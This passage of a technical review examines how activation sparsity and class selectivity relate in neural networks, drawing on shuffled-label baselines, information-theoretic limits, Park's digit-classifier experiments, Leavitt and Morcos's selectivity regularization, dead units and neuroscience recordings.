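| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 0.80 | 50% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 0.38 | 20% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 0.91 | 2% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.2% |

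With many classes, the index depends almost entirely on the fraction f of classes that activate the unit, and is close to (1 − f)/(1 + f). A unit that responds to 50 of 1,000 classes therefore looks more selective than one that responds to two of ten, even though knowing that the first unit fired only narrows the image down to 50 classes.

This links sparsity to the index through the measurement itself. As such a unit responds to fewer classes, its firing rate falls and its index rises, and the index is already above 0.9 when the unit still responds to 53 classes. Gale and colleagues found that 1,487 of the 2,239 units they tested in AlexNet's second fully connected layer had an index above 0.9. Each of those units could still respond to dozens of classes, and the low precision of most of them supports that reading.

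### Small samples

A unit that responds to only one image, like the one Gale and colleagues constructed, has a class selectivity index of 1 only because that image has to belong to some class. The same problem affects units that respond to a few images. Suppose a unit fires equally strongly on ten images, and three of them belong to the same one of ten equally sized classes. The other nine classes share seven images, or 0.78 each on average, so the index is (3 − 0.78)/(3 + 0.78), or 0.59. This result is unremarkable, because if ten firings fall on classes at random, some class receives three or more of them about 60% of the time.

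The next table gives typical results for units that fire at random, with no relation to the ten classes.

| Number of images that activate the unit | Typical number from the most frequent class | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 15 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 115 | 0.08 |

A layer of rarely active units can have a high average index by chance alone, so a plot of the index against sparsity will show the two rising together. More classes make the problem worse. With 1,000 classes, a unit that fires ten times, once for each of ten classes, has an index of 0.98.

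Rare firing also inflates the index when the few images that activate a unit all share a class. Leavitt and Morcos describe a unit that responds to only ten images, all of cats, in a test set with 1,000 images in each of ten classes. Its index is 1, but its precision over the 1,000 highest-ranked images is 0.11, barely above the minimum of 0.1, because 990 of those images have an activation of zero.

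Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with place cells, neurons that respond to an animal's location. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, recorded such cells in mice running along a track. Positions on the track correspond to classes, and the score measures how much information each spike carries about position. The average cell was active in about 27 intervals of 50 milliseconds per session. Scores fell as the recordings got longer, as expected if short recordings inflate them. One cell with statistically significant tuning to position scored lower than a less active cell without significant tuning.

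The simplest safeguard is to require a minimum number of activations. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating text samples in 2 million tokens (words and word fragments). Together with a second filter, this removed 51% of latents from dictionaries of about 65,000 entries and 79% from dictionaries of about a million. Conclusions drawn after such filtering apply to the remaining latents, which activate more often.

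### The shuffled-label baseline

A better safeguard is to measure how high a unit's index would be if its activity had nothing to do with class. The researcher shuffles the labels among the images and recalculates the index, repeating this perhaps a thousand times to get a baseline distribution. Shuffling removes only the connection between activations and labels, preserving the unit's firing rate, the strength of its activations and the size of each class.

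For a unit that fires once, every shuffle gives an index of 1, so an index of 1 is no evidence of selectivity. For the unit that fires ten times, about 60% of shuffles give 0.59 or more. If layer B receives 1,000 images, each unit fires on 100 of them and has an index of 1, but most of its shuffles give about 0.2. The test can show less about a unit that fires only a few times, even if its index is 1. Three random firings fall in the same one of ten classes 1% of the time, so among 1,000 units that each fire three times at random, about ten will pass a test at the 1% level.

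Tests on many units therefore need a stricter standard. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding neurons related to an animal's behaviour, tests each pair of a neuron and a behavioural variable in up to two stages. A pair passes the first stage only if its mutual information is higher than in all of 100 shuffles. The second stage uses many more shuffles, and a pair passes only if at most four of them match or exceed the real value.

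*INTENSE* shuffles a neuron's activity by sliding the whole record along in time and wrapping the end round to the beginning, which keeps neighbouring moments together. Shuffling the moments freely would break up runs of activity and make chance results look rarer than they are. Sheintuch and colleagues found that more neurons passed as place cells with free shuffling than with cyclic shuffling. Video frames and words from the same document are also related to their neighbours, so researchers who test artificial units on them need similar care.

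Subtracting the average shuffled score from the real one corrects too much. Sheintuch and colleagues tested this on simulated cells whose true scores they knew. After a full 20-minute session, subtraction recovered only 86% of the true value. Shuffling spreads a cell's activity over more positions than a tuned cell covers, so shuffled data contain more bias than the original. Their alternative estimates the ratio of the two biases by comparing a short sample with the full one, and it reached 95% of the true value within 11 minutes. Subtraction causes a similar problem for the selectivity index. If a unit fires ten times, all for one class, its shuffles average about 0.5, so subtraction would roughly halve its score even though it is perfectly selective.

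Passing the permutation test shows that a unit's activity is related to class, but the relation may be weak. A fixed cutoff on the score requires a strong relation, so the two criteria can select different units. *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans* compared a cutoff with a permutation test and found that they selected different subsets of neurons in both species.

Passing a shuffled-label test does not show that training produced a unit's selectivity. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) simulated 14 networks of neurons with random connections. On average, about 36% of the cells were significantly selective by this test, and in one network 82% were. The selectivity was weak but similar to that recorded in real neurons. To attribute selectivity to learning, a researcher also has to compare the trained network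 with an untrained one.

### The information limit

A rarely active unit can be highly selective and still carry little information about the class of a typical input. Suppose the only thing known about a unit is whether it fired. If it fires on a fraction f of inputs, the uncertainty about whether it will fire on the next one, its entropy, is

H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f).

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, point out that a unit's mutual information with the class cannot exceed the unit's entropy. A unit that fires 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits. Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A layer would therefore need at least 42 such units to identify the class from their pattern of firing, while four units would be enough in principle if each fired half the time.

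The limit applies even to a perfect class detector, such as a unit in layer B. The unit provides the full 3.3 bits when it fires, but it fires on only a tenth of images. It provides 0.15 bits on the rest, so it averages the 0.47 bits mentioned earlier. With 1,000 classes, a perfect detector averages only 0.011 bits out of nearly 10.

Mutual information can therefore rank highly selective units near the bottom when there are many classes. To avoid this, Amjad and colleagues proposed Kullback–Leibler selectivity, which compares a unit's activity on each class with its activity overall and takes the largest difference. For a perfect detector of one class, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, which is 3.3 bits with ten classes and nearly 10 bits with 1,000. The choice of measure can reverse the apparent relation between sparsity and selectivity, because as a perfect detector's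 class gets rarer, its mutual information falls, its Kullback–Leibler selectivity rises and its selectivity index stays at 1.

The same conflict appears in trained networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without batch normalization, which rescales each unit's inputs during training. Batch normalization lowered the units' selectivity index but raised their mutual information with the class. Morcos and colleagues conclude that it discourages units that concentrate on one class and encourages units with information about several.

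H(f) limits only the information about the class that comes from whether a unit fires, and the strength of its activation can carry more. Layer C's units are always active, so a threshold of zero yields no information about the class, while a threshold of 3 yields 0.47 bits, the same as for layer B. Amjad and colleagues used a threshold of zero for their ReLU networks. Dividing activation strength more finely made little difference to how their units ranked, but a threshold of zero would have missed all the selectivity in a layer like C.

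A layer can also carry information about the class when none of its units does individually. Amjad and colleagues describe two units that each fire on half the inputs of class A and half the inputs of class B. Each unit has a selectivity index of 0 if it always fires with the same strength, and neither alone carries any information about the class. But if each input of class A makes exactly one of them fire, and each input of class B makes both or neither fire, the two together identify the class without error.

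## Experiments that measure both in the same network

The definitions allow almost any combination of activation sparsity and class selectivity, so only measurements can show which combinations occur in trained networks. In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Bristol, Park measured both properties in small digit classifiers while varying ordinary training settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. The training did not directly reward or penalize either property.

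### Eighteen digit classifiers

The main networks had one to five hidden layers of 256 sigmoid units. Park trained them on 60,000 MNIST images for 30 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 50 images, with three runs per setting. After each epoch, Park averaged Hoyer sparsity over the test images, so this score measures population sparseness, and averaged the selectivity index over the units. For networks with several hidden layers, Park averaged the layers' scores.

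The thesis compares four optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adagrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients, so steps shrink during training. Adadelta uses a running average instead of the sum, so older gradients count less. Adam also uses a running average of squared gradients and combines it with momentum, a running average of the gradients themselves. For each optimizer, Park first searched for the learning rate that gave the best accuracy.

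The table gives the scores after the last epoch, with sparsity first and class selectivity second.

| Hidden layers | SGD | Adagrad | Adadelta | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.238, 0.328 | 0.608, 0.654 | 0.331, 0.410 | 0.315, 0.392 |
| 2 | 0.153, 0.265 | 0.454, 0.584 | 0.269, 0.395 | 0.336, 0.448 |
| 3 | 0.137, 0.250 | 0.430, 0.512 | 0.329, 0.460 | 0.390, 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.219, 0.344 | 0.415, 0.426 | 0.387, 0.524 | 0.430, 0.580 |
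| 5 | – | – | 0.406, 0.544 | 0.451, 0.611 |

All but two of these networks classified more than 97% of the test images correctly. The four-layer SGD network reached 94.3%, and the four-layer Adagrad network only 68.1%. Park left out five-layer networks trained with SGD and Adagrad because their accuracy was so low.

The two scores usually moved together. With Adam, sparsity rose from 0.315 to 0.451 and selectivity from 0.392 to 0.611 as the network grew from one layer to five. With Adagrad, extra layers lowered both. With SGD, both fell from one layer to three and rose again at four. Across the 17 networks with accuracy above 94%, the correlation between the two scores is 0.97. The sparser network has the lower selectivity in only nine of the 136 pairs of these networks, and in those nine neither score differs by more than 0.05.

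In one such pair, the three-layer networks trained with Adagrad and Adam, the Adagrad network was sparser (0.430 against 0.390) but slightly less selective (0.512 against 0.522), and both had an accuracy of about 98%. A four-layer Adam network was as sparse as the three-layer Adagrad network but more selective (0.580 against 0.512). These differences are modest, and with three runs per setting, some may be due to chance.

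Other settings tended to move both scores in the same direction. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, lowered both with every optimizer, along with accuracy. Adding a convolutional stage before the hidden layer raised both, except with Adagrad. Batches that contained only one digit raised both with SGD and Adam, although accuracy fell.

### A shared dependence on resting activity

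Part of this correlation may come from how the two measures are calculated. Sigmoid units always have positive activations, which lowers both the selectivity index and Hoyer sparsity. For example, a unit that averages 0.6 on its favoured digit and 0.3 on the rest has an index of 0.33. If all its activations drop by 0.2, the averages become 0.4 and 0.1 and the index rises to 0.6, although the difference between them is still 0.3. Hoyer sparsity also rises when the activations of every unit in a layer drop like this. In the earlier example, subtracting 1 from every activation in layer C raises its sparsity from 0.27 to 0.76 and its selectivity from 0.67 to 1.

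A training setting that lowers overall activity can therefore raise both scores without increasing the differences between a unit's responses to different digits. Park does not report average activations, so it is unclear how much of the joint rise comes from lower activity. Repeating the experiment and either subtracting each unit's lowest activation before calculating the scores or using ReLU units could show this. Park mentions ReLU as an alternative but warns that the scores would then need a different interpretation.

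### Exceptions in accurate networks

During training, sparsity and selectivity both rose in the one-layer networks trained with SGD, Adadelta and Adam. With Adagrad, both started high and fell while accuracy improved, so the two scores can move together in either direction as a network learns. They tracked each other less closely when Park plotted one against the other for every epoch. In the one-layer Adam network and the two-layer SGD network, selectivity stayed roughly constant as sparsity rose. In the one-layer Adadelta network, selectivity fell as sparsity rose. Park also describes both scores in that network as rising over training, so the opposite movement probably occurred in only some epochs.

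The effect of batch size depended on the optimizer. With SGD and Adam, smaller batches raised both sparsity and selectivity, and the increase was large with batches of one or five images, although accuracy hardly changed. With Adadelta, both scores were highest with batches of 50. With batches of five or ten, sparsity rose over the epochs while selectivity fell. With Adagrad, batch size made little difference to either score.

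Among accurate networks, sparsity and selectivity diverged most clearly when a single hidden layer was widened from 64 units to 768. The extra width raised both scores with most optimizers and lowered both with SGD and batches of 50. With SGD and batches of one, however, wider layers were sparser but less selective. These networks were at least as accurate as those trained with the other optimizers. The formula for Hoyer sparsity does not explain the rise in sparsity, because a layer with a quarter of its units equally active scores slightly lower with 768 units (0.52) than with 64 (0.57). Park found no explanation for the fall in selectivity.

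Both scores tended to peak at a higher learning rate than accuracy did. With SGD, accuracy was highest at a rate of 0.1, while sparsity and selectivity were highest between 1 and 10. Sparsity and selectivity did not always peak at the same rate. With Adam, accuracy was highest at a rate of 0.001. Selectivity began to fall at about 0.01, but sparsity did not begin to fall until about 1. Park saw the scores diverge in this way only at learning rates above the one that gave the best accuracy.

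Adam's β₂ setting controls how slowly old squared gradients fade from the running average. Between 0.4 and 0.7, a higher β₂ lowered sparsity and raised selectivity. Few people use values this low, since the usual setting is 0.999, but the result shows that an optimizer setting can move the two scores in opposite directions.

### Networks that failed to learn

Sparsity and selectivity differed most in networks that had not learned the task. With SGD at learning rates above 100, sparsity was very high and selectivity was zero. Adagrad gave a similar result in a network with a convolutional stage, with sparsity of about 0.35 and selectivity close to zero. Park attributes that network's very poor accuracy to an architecture that did not suit Adagrad.

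The SGD result is likely due to huge steps producing huge weights. A sigmoid unit with huge weights can stay near 0 or near 1 whatever the image. A layer of such units would resemble layer A, which is sparse but unselective. Confirming this would require looking at individual units, which Park did not do.

The four-layer Adagrad network is an intermediate case, with an accuracy of 68.1%, a sparsity of 0.415 and a selectivity of 0.426. The five-layer Adadelta network, with an accuracy of 97.2%, had almost the same sparsity (0.406) but a selectivity of 0.544. This selectivity gap of 0.118 is larger than any between accurate networks with similar sparsity. However, sparsity and selectivity did not always diverge when accuracy was low. When Park trained a network with Adadelta on images sorted by digit, accuracy was very low, but both scores stayed similar to those of the other optimizers.

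The failed networks show that training can produce a sparse layer with no class selectivity, which the definitions already allowed. They are weak evidence about networks that work, because the easiest way to get zero selectivity is for the hidden units not to distinguish the digits at all, and a network can't classify digits if no combination of its hidden units distinguishes them. In networks that did learn the digits, sparsity and selectivity diverged only slightly.

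### Explaining Park's results

Park set out to find which conditions change sparsity and selectivity, and offers explanations only tentatively. One suggestion is that both properties increase when training fluctuates more. In a formula that the thesis takes from earlier work, the size of the fluctuations in SGD is

g = learning rate ÷ (1 − momentum) × (N ÷ B − 1),

where N is the number of training images and B is the batch size. With a learning rate of 0.1, no momentum and batches of 50, g is about 120. Batches of one raise it to about 6,000, and a momentum of 0.9 raises it tenfold at either batch size. Separately, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all raised both scores with SGD, up to a point.

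Park also combined a batch size of one with a momentum of 0.9, which makes g about 60,000. Selectivity fell below that of the basic network, and accuracy fell too. This is consistent with the idea that moderate fluctuations raise the scores and excessive ones lower them, but without a predicted turning point, many other patterns would fit that idea too. The idea also does not extend to Adadelta and Adagrad, where smaller batches add noise to training but did not raise the scores.

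The thesis also suggests that sparsity and selectivity reduce accuracy. Park bases this on networks in which extra layers raised both scores while accuracy fell. But with Adam, accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 98.0%, while sparsity rose by 43% and selectivity by 56%. The one-layer Adagrad network had the highest scores for both, and its accuracy was 98.1%. Where accuracy did fall noticeably, the number of layers had also changed, and deep sigmoid networks can be hard to train for other reasons.

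The thesis used one small dataset of simple images, one type of hidden unit and one measure of each property. Park acknowledges that the selectivity index can mislead and that averaging scores over layers may be inappropriate. Two networks with the same average could have quite different layers. In four-layer networks trained with SGD and Adadelta, for example, both scores were quite high in the first layer and lower in the second, while with Adagrad they fell from layer to layer. The thesis did not measure lifetime sparseness, so it is unclear whether units became active on fewer images or each image merely activated fewer units strongly.

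*The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* removed small weights from networks of different widths and found that wider networks needed more weights. It cites the thesis as possible support for the idea that each unit in a wider network does a narrower job. Its experiments measured neither activation sparsity nor class selectivity, so they do not replicate the thesis or fill the gaps described above.

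### Changing selectivity directly

Changing the batch size or the optimizer affects many properties of a network at once. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed class selectivity deliberately, by adding it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Their loss is

loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean selectivity index).

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The mean index averages over the units in each layer, then over layers, so that layers with many units do not dominate. It excludes the output layer because those units must be selective for the network to classify anything. A positive α rewards selectivity, a negative α penalizes it, and an α of zero gives ordinary training. The selectivity index suits this purpose because it is differentiable, so training can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it.

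They trained 20 networks at each value of α. Most of the results concern ResNet18, trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet20, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, ResNet18 had a mean index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. An α of −1 lowered the index to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. At −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Stronger penalties made accuracy worse.

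Lowering selectivity did not improve ResNet20's accuracy, but Leavitt and Morcos could reduce the network's mean index by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. In VGG16, a third image classifier, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about one point. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest positive α they tried. At an α of 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

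These results show that accurate classifiers can have units with very little class selectivity. They also cast doubt on the simple explanation that selectivity and sparsity rose together in Park's networks because learning to classify requires selective units and selectivity produces sparsity. However, Leavitt and Morcos changed only selectivity, so their finding that raising it is harmful cannot be extended to activation sparsity.

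### Selectivity in combinations of units

A network could satisfy the penalty without losing any class information by spreading it over combinations of units. Suppose a layer has four units that each detect a different one of four classes, so each has a selectivity index of 1. Another layer could have one unit that fires for every class and three that fire for classes 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, respectively. Their average index is only 0.38, but the next layer can recover the original four detectors by adding and subtracting their activations.

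Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. They first compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores differences that a rotation or another reversible linear change could produce. If the penalty only spread selectivity over combinations of units, a penalized network should resemble an ordinary one about as closely as it resembles another penalized network with a different random start. Penalized networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other at every value of α for ResNet20, and at every value except −0.1 for ResNet18. The penalty had therefore done more than rotate the activations, though such a change could in principle still leave selectivity in combinations of units.

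Their other test looked for that selectivity directly. In each layer, they searched for the rotation that maximized the average selectivity index on one set of images, then measured the index on another set. The recovered index fell as the penalty grew stronger, which supports the conclusion that the penalty really suppressed selectivity. But it was always higher than the index of the units themselves, so some selectivity remained in combinations of units.

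In the last two convolutional layers, the recoverable index hardly changed with the penalty. This is unsurprising near the output, because the output layer has to separate the classes using weighted sums of the activations it receives. Low selectivity in single units near the output may therefore be weak evidence of how well the whole layer separates the classes.

The index requires non-negative activations, but rotated activations can be negative, so Leavitt and Morcos subtracted the lowest value along each direction before computing the recovered index. As in the sigmoid example, subtracting a constant can raise the index by itself. The fall in the recovered index with stronger penalties is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap between combinations and single units.

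### Whether selectivity brought sparsity with it

Rare firing can inflate the selectivity index, so Leavitt and Morcos checked whether rewarding selectivity had simply made units fire rarely. They called a unit sparse if it was inactive for at least half of the images. In ResNet18, sparse units made up more than 10% of the total only when α was 10 or more, far above the value at which accuracy had already dropped by over four points. Nearly all the other units responded to nearly every image.

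ResNet20 gained more sparse units as the reward for selectivity grew. But at an α of 0.7, most units still responded to over 80% of images, although accuracy had already fallen by five points. Selectivity can therefore increase a good deal in a trained network while most units still fire for most inputs, as in layer C.

This is stronger evidence of a separation than the small differences in Park's table, because it comes from deliberately changing one property and checking the other. But the check was coarse. Because each unit is the average of a whole feature map, a filter that came to respond at one position instead of fifty would still count as active. Leavitt and Morcos also did not calculate population sparseness, so they could have missed activity becoming concentrated in fewer units without any falling silent.

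ResNet20 had more dead units when the reward for selectivity was stronger. A dead unit counts as having an index of 0, so the average index rose reliably with α only after Leavitt and Morcos excluded these units. They then repeated the training with leaky ReLU units, which output a small negative number for a negative pre-activation and so keep receiving corrections. No units died, but accuracy still collapsed at high α, so dead units were not the main reason that rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy.

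They also measured each unit's precision over its most activating images, using as many images as the test set had per class. Precision generally rose and fell with the selectivity index, except in ResNet20 with a strong reward for selectivity, where many units had also become sparse. Some of the increase in the index there probably came from units firing rarely.

### Robustness, and another meaning of "sparsity"

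*On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) used the same loss to study how selectivity affects accuracy on altered images. Networks with lower selectivity did better on images with natural forms of damage, such as blur. In ResNet18, mean accuracy on damaged images rose by up to four percentage points. But the same networks did worse against adversarial attacks, which use small, calculated changes to the pixels to mislead the network.

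The paper describes class selectivity as a measure of the "sparsity" of a network's semantic representations, meaning that information about a class is concentrated in few units. It reports neither firing rates nor population sparseness. When Leavitt and Morcos write that sparse semantic representations resist adversarial attacks, they mean that networks with class-selective units resist them. Treating this as a result about activation sparsity assumes that class selectivity and activation sparsity are linked, which needs to be tested.

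They did measure a related property, the number of dimensions a layer needs to account for 90% of the variation in its activations. Lower selectivity went with more dimensions throughout ResNet20 and in the early layers of ResNet18. This suggests that penalizing selectivity spreads activity over more independent directions. But we can't tell from the number of dimensions how many units are active on one image. In layer B of the earlier example, only ten of the 100 units are active on each image, and the layer needs nine dimensions. If all 100 units were active on every image, the layer would need many more dimensions if their strengths varied independently, but only one if they rose and fell together.

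### Selectivity for single images

Studies that compare artificial networks with the brain often use "selectivity" to mean lifetime sparseness, as neuroscientists do. In *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, Bryan Tripp compared AlexNet and VGG-16 with monkey neurons recorded by Lehky and colleagues, using the same measure, kurtosis, and nearly the same pictures. To match the number of neurons, Tripp took 674 units from each of the last three layers of both networks.

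The neurons came from the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognizing objects, and their population sparseness was higher than their lifetime sparseness. In all six artificial layers, lifetime sparseness was higher. Population sparseness was similar in the layers and the monkeys, so the difference came from the layers' higher lifetime sparseness, which was largely due to a minority of units that fired very rarely. Kurtosis is very high for such units, about 800 for one that fires on a single picture out of 806.

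The choice of units may have contributed to the difference. Tripp selected the units with the highest peak activations in each layer, and a unit with one very strong response tends to have high kurtosis. The monkey recordings involved no such selection. The network's pictures also had a lower resolution than those the monkeys saw, although the objects remained easy to identify. The comparison shows that similar population sparseness can occur with very different lifetime sparseness, even when the formula and the pictures are the same, but it does not settle the question of class selectivity.

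Dora, Bohte and Pennartz (2021), in *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding Accounts for Emergence of Complex Neural Response*, asked which units are responsible for population sparseness. Their network models the visual cortex as four areas, each of which learns to predict the activity of the area below. They trained it without labels on 2,000 photographs of airplanes and cars, using regularization that penalized the total activity of the units and the size of the weights.

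Dora and colleagues used kurtosis to measure both properties. Before measuring sparseness, they divided each unit's activations by that unit's average, the same control that Lehky and colleagues had used. They also excluded dead units, which made up most of the upper areas. In the third area, 694 of 6,272 units were active, and in the fourth, 871 of 4,096.

They then removed the 10% of units with the highest selectivity for images and measured sparseness again. In a separate test, they removed the 10% with the widest response range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of a unit's activations. In the regularized network, removing the selective units reduced sparseness much more than removing the wide-range units in every area except the first. Without regularization, removing the selective units had the larger effect only in the lower areas, and removing the wide-range units had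 the larger effect in the higher ones. Recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex had also linked sparseness more closely to response range than to selectivity.

Only in the network regularized with a penalty on activity did population sparseness in the higher areas depend mainly on units that responded to few images. The penalty suppressed moderate responses, which left units that were silent on most images and active on a few.

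The measurement method probably strengthened the effect. If a unit fires on only one of 2,000 images, dividing its activations by their average turns that activation into 2,000, however weak it was. The image will look extremely sparse because of that unit, and removing the unit will make the sparseness disappear. Dora and colleagues acknowledge that strong regularization can inflate their sparseness scores in this way. Repeating the removal test without dividing by the average, or with a measure less sensitive to extreme values, would show how much of the effect remains.

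Selectivity and sparseness also changed differently across the network's areas. Selectivity for images rose from the lowest area to the highest, even in simpler, linear versions of the model without regularization. Sparseness rose steadily only with regularization, and without it rose and then fell. Dora and colleagues attribute the fall to the top area, which receives no predictions from above to constrain its activity. They suggest that such differences could explain why experiments on real brains disagree about whether sparseness increases from one visual area to the next.

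Dora and colleagues, like Tripp, measured selectivity only for single images, so their results do not show whether the selective units preferred airplanes or cars.

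## How units become sparse without becoming class selective

In Park's failed networks, activity was sparse but the units did not respond more strongly to any particular digit. Units that have stopped responding to the input would produce this result. Training can also make activity sparse while the units still respond, through pressures that do not depend on the labels.

### Units stuck off or on

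A ReLU unit usually dies when an update makes its pre-activation negative on every input. Its weights then receive no gradient, so it can recover only if something else shifts its pre-activation, such as a change in the layers below. According to the 2024 survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions*, high learning rates and large negative biases make the problem worse.

Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, counted dead units in a ResNet-18 image classifier during training on CIFAR-10. The number rose sharply early on, especially at high learning rates, and very few units recovered. Stronger weight penalties also killed more units.

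They attribute part of the effect to the random fluctuations of SGD, which affect only live units. A fluctuation can push a live unit into the inactive region but can't push a dead unit back out. In small networks trained on 10,000 MNIST images, they found that the fluctuations alone killed about as many units as ordinary SGD. Random noise applied to every weight, including those of dead units, killed far fewer.

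In *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, Evci (2018) killed single units by raising the learning rate for one unit at a time, and most of them stayed dead for the rest of training. Evci counts a unit as dead if replacing its activation with its average has little effect on the loss. This includes units that are not silent but output the same high value for every input.

Sigmoid units can get stuck near 0 or near 1. The gradient of a unit with activation a is a(1 − a), which is at most 0.25 and falls to about 0.00005 at a pre-activation of 10 or −10. A unit that a large update has pushed that far receives almost no further correction. If a few of a layer's units are stuck near 1 and the rest are stuck near 0, the layer resembles layer A in the earlier example, which is sparse but carries no information about class.

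When only some of the units die, population sparseness rises, as in the earlier calculation with added dead units, but the remaining units need not become more selective. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) call this kind of sparsity "misleading" because the layer is equivalent to a smaller one that fires densely.

A wide network can lose many units before its accuracy drops much. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues encouraged units to die in a ResNet-50 and removed them during training. With about 62% of its units removed, the network reached 71.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.0% for the full network.

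Some units that look dead may only be learning slowly. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (2018) points out that a unit that fires on few training inputs also receives few corrections, so its weights take longer to settle. On a small test set, such a unit may be indistinguishable from a dead one.

### Sparse responses in the auditory cortex

In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) found sparse activity without narrow tuning in awake rats. They played tones, sweeps, bursts of noise and natural sounds, and recorded neurons one at a time with a method that doesn't favour the most active cells. At any instant, fewer than 5% of neurons typically responded to a sound by increasing their firing rate by more than 20 spikes per second.

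The neurons' tuning was broad, so the sparseness did not come from neurons responding only to a small range of pitches. Hromádka and colleagues trace it to three other causes. Half the neurons did not respond detectably to any of the simple sounds. Many responses were brief, confined to one of the three 50-millisecond periods the researchers examined. Most responses were also small, and only about a quarter of the statistically significant ones exceeded 20 spikes per second.

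The unresponsive neurons raise population sparseness just as dead units do, although they might have responded to sounds outside the experiment. The small responses count as silence only because they fall below the threshold. Brief responses have no counterpart in an ordinary image classifier, where a unit has one activation per image. The study measured tuning to pitch, not to labelled classes, so it is only an analogy for class selectivity. But it shows that having few active neurons is weak evidence of narrow tuning.

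### Penalties, biases and noise

The most direct way to make a layer sparse is to add an activation penalty to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ × Σ|a|,

where the sum runs over the layer's activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every positive activation down equally hard, whatever the label. An activation stays above zero only if reducing it further would raise the task loss by more than it saves in penalty. In a classifier, the task loss depends on the labels, so the labels can still affect which activations survive.

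A network can also reduce an activation penalty without becoming sparser. If it halves every activation in a layer and doubles the outgoing weights, the penalty halves, but the output stays the same and every unit fires as often as before. Researchers often constrain the size of the weights to prevent this. Even then, the sparsity may come from dead units. When Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues used an activation penalty, most of the units in their network died.

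Lowering a unit's bias makes the unit fire less often for every class, but the effect on its selectivity index depends on whether it already responds more strongly to one class. The table shows what happens when the bias falls by 2 in each of two invented ReLU units, with ten equally common classes. For each class, a unit's pre-activations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Before the change, unit 1's average pre-activation is 0 for every class, while unit 2's is 0.5 for one class and 0 for the others.

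| | Firing rate before | Firing rate after | Selectivity index before | Selectivity index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, no preference | 50% | 2.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2, weak preference | 52% | 2.7% | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Both units now fire about a twentieth as often. Unit 2's index doubles because inputs from the class it responds to most still cross the threshold fairly often, while inputs from other classes rarely do. Unit 1 responds equally to all classes, so it becomes sparse but remains unselective.

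Training on noisy inputs can lower the biases without any penalty on activations. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from noisy copies, without using class labels. The noise shifts each unit's pre-activation up or down. If the pre-activation is far below zero, the activation stays at zero and the unit doesn't pass the noise on. If it is close to zero, ReLU passes on the upward shifts but cuts off the downward ones, so the noise raises the average activation and makes the reconstruction worse. Training therefore favours units whose pre-activations are well below zero on most inputs and well above it on a few.

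As the noise increased, fewer units were active on each input. At first no units died, but longer training with the Adam optimizer eventually killed many. With enough noise, the units learned to detect edges at particular angles, or small spots that contrast with their surroundings. Edges and spots occur in pictures of trucks and frogs alike, so these units probably had little class selectivity, but the study did not measure it.

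The same effect appeared in other networks, including small GPT-2-style language models. At one noise level, the share of active units fell from 17% to 6% in the first layer, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. No units died, and the layers stayed sparse after the noise was removed. In AlexNet, however, the extra sparsity came from dead units, and accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62%. Reducing the number of dead units did not restore accuracy, so they were probably not the main reason for the drop. Sigmoid units did not become sparse in the same way, because noise has little effect on them when they are strongly on or strongly off.

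### Sparsity with random labels

Transformers can become sparse without added noise or an activation penalty. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, trained the language model T5-Base with ReLU units. About half of its activations were nonzero at the start, because random weights produce roughly as many positive pre-activations as negative ones. By the end of training, only 2.7% were nonzero on average, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers.

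In the first layer of a pretrained T5 model, every unit fired on at least some of 409,600 inputs, but about 93.5% of the units fired on fewer than 10% of them. The other layers were similar, so dead units did not explain the model's sparsity. Lomeli and colleagues trained a similarly sparse ReLU model in which many units were dead, so two models can have similar percentages of zeros for different reasons.

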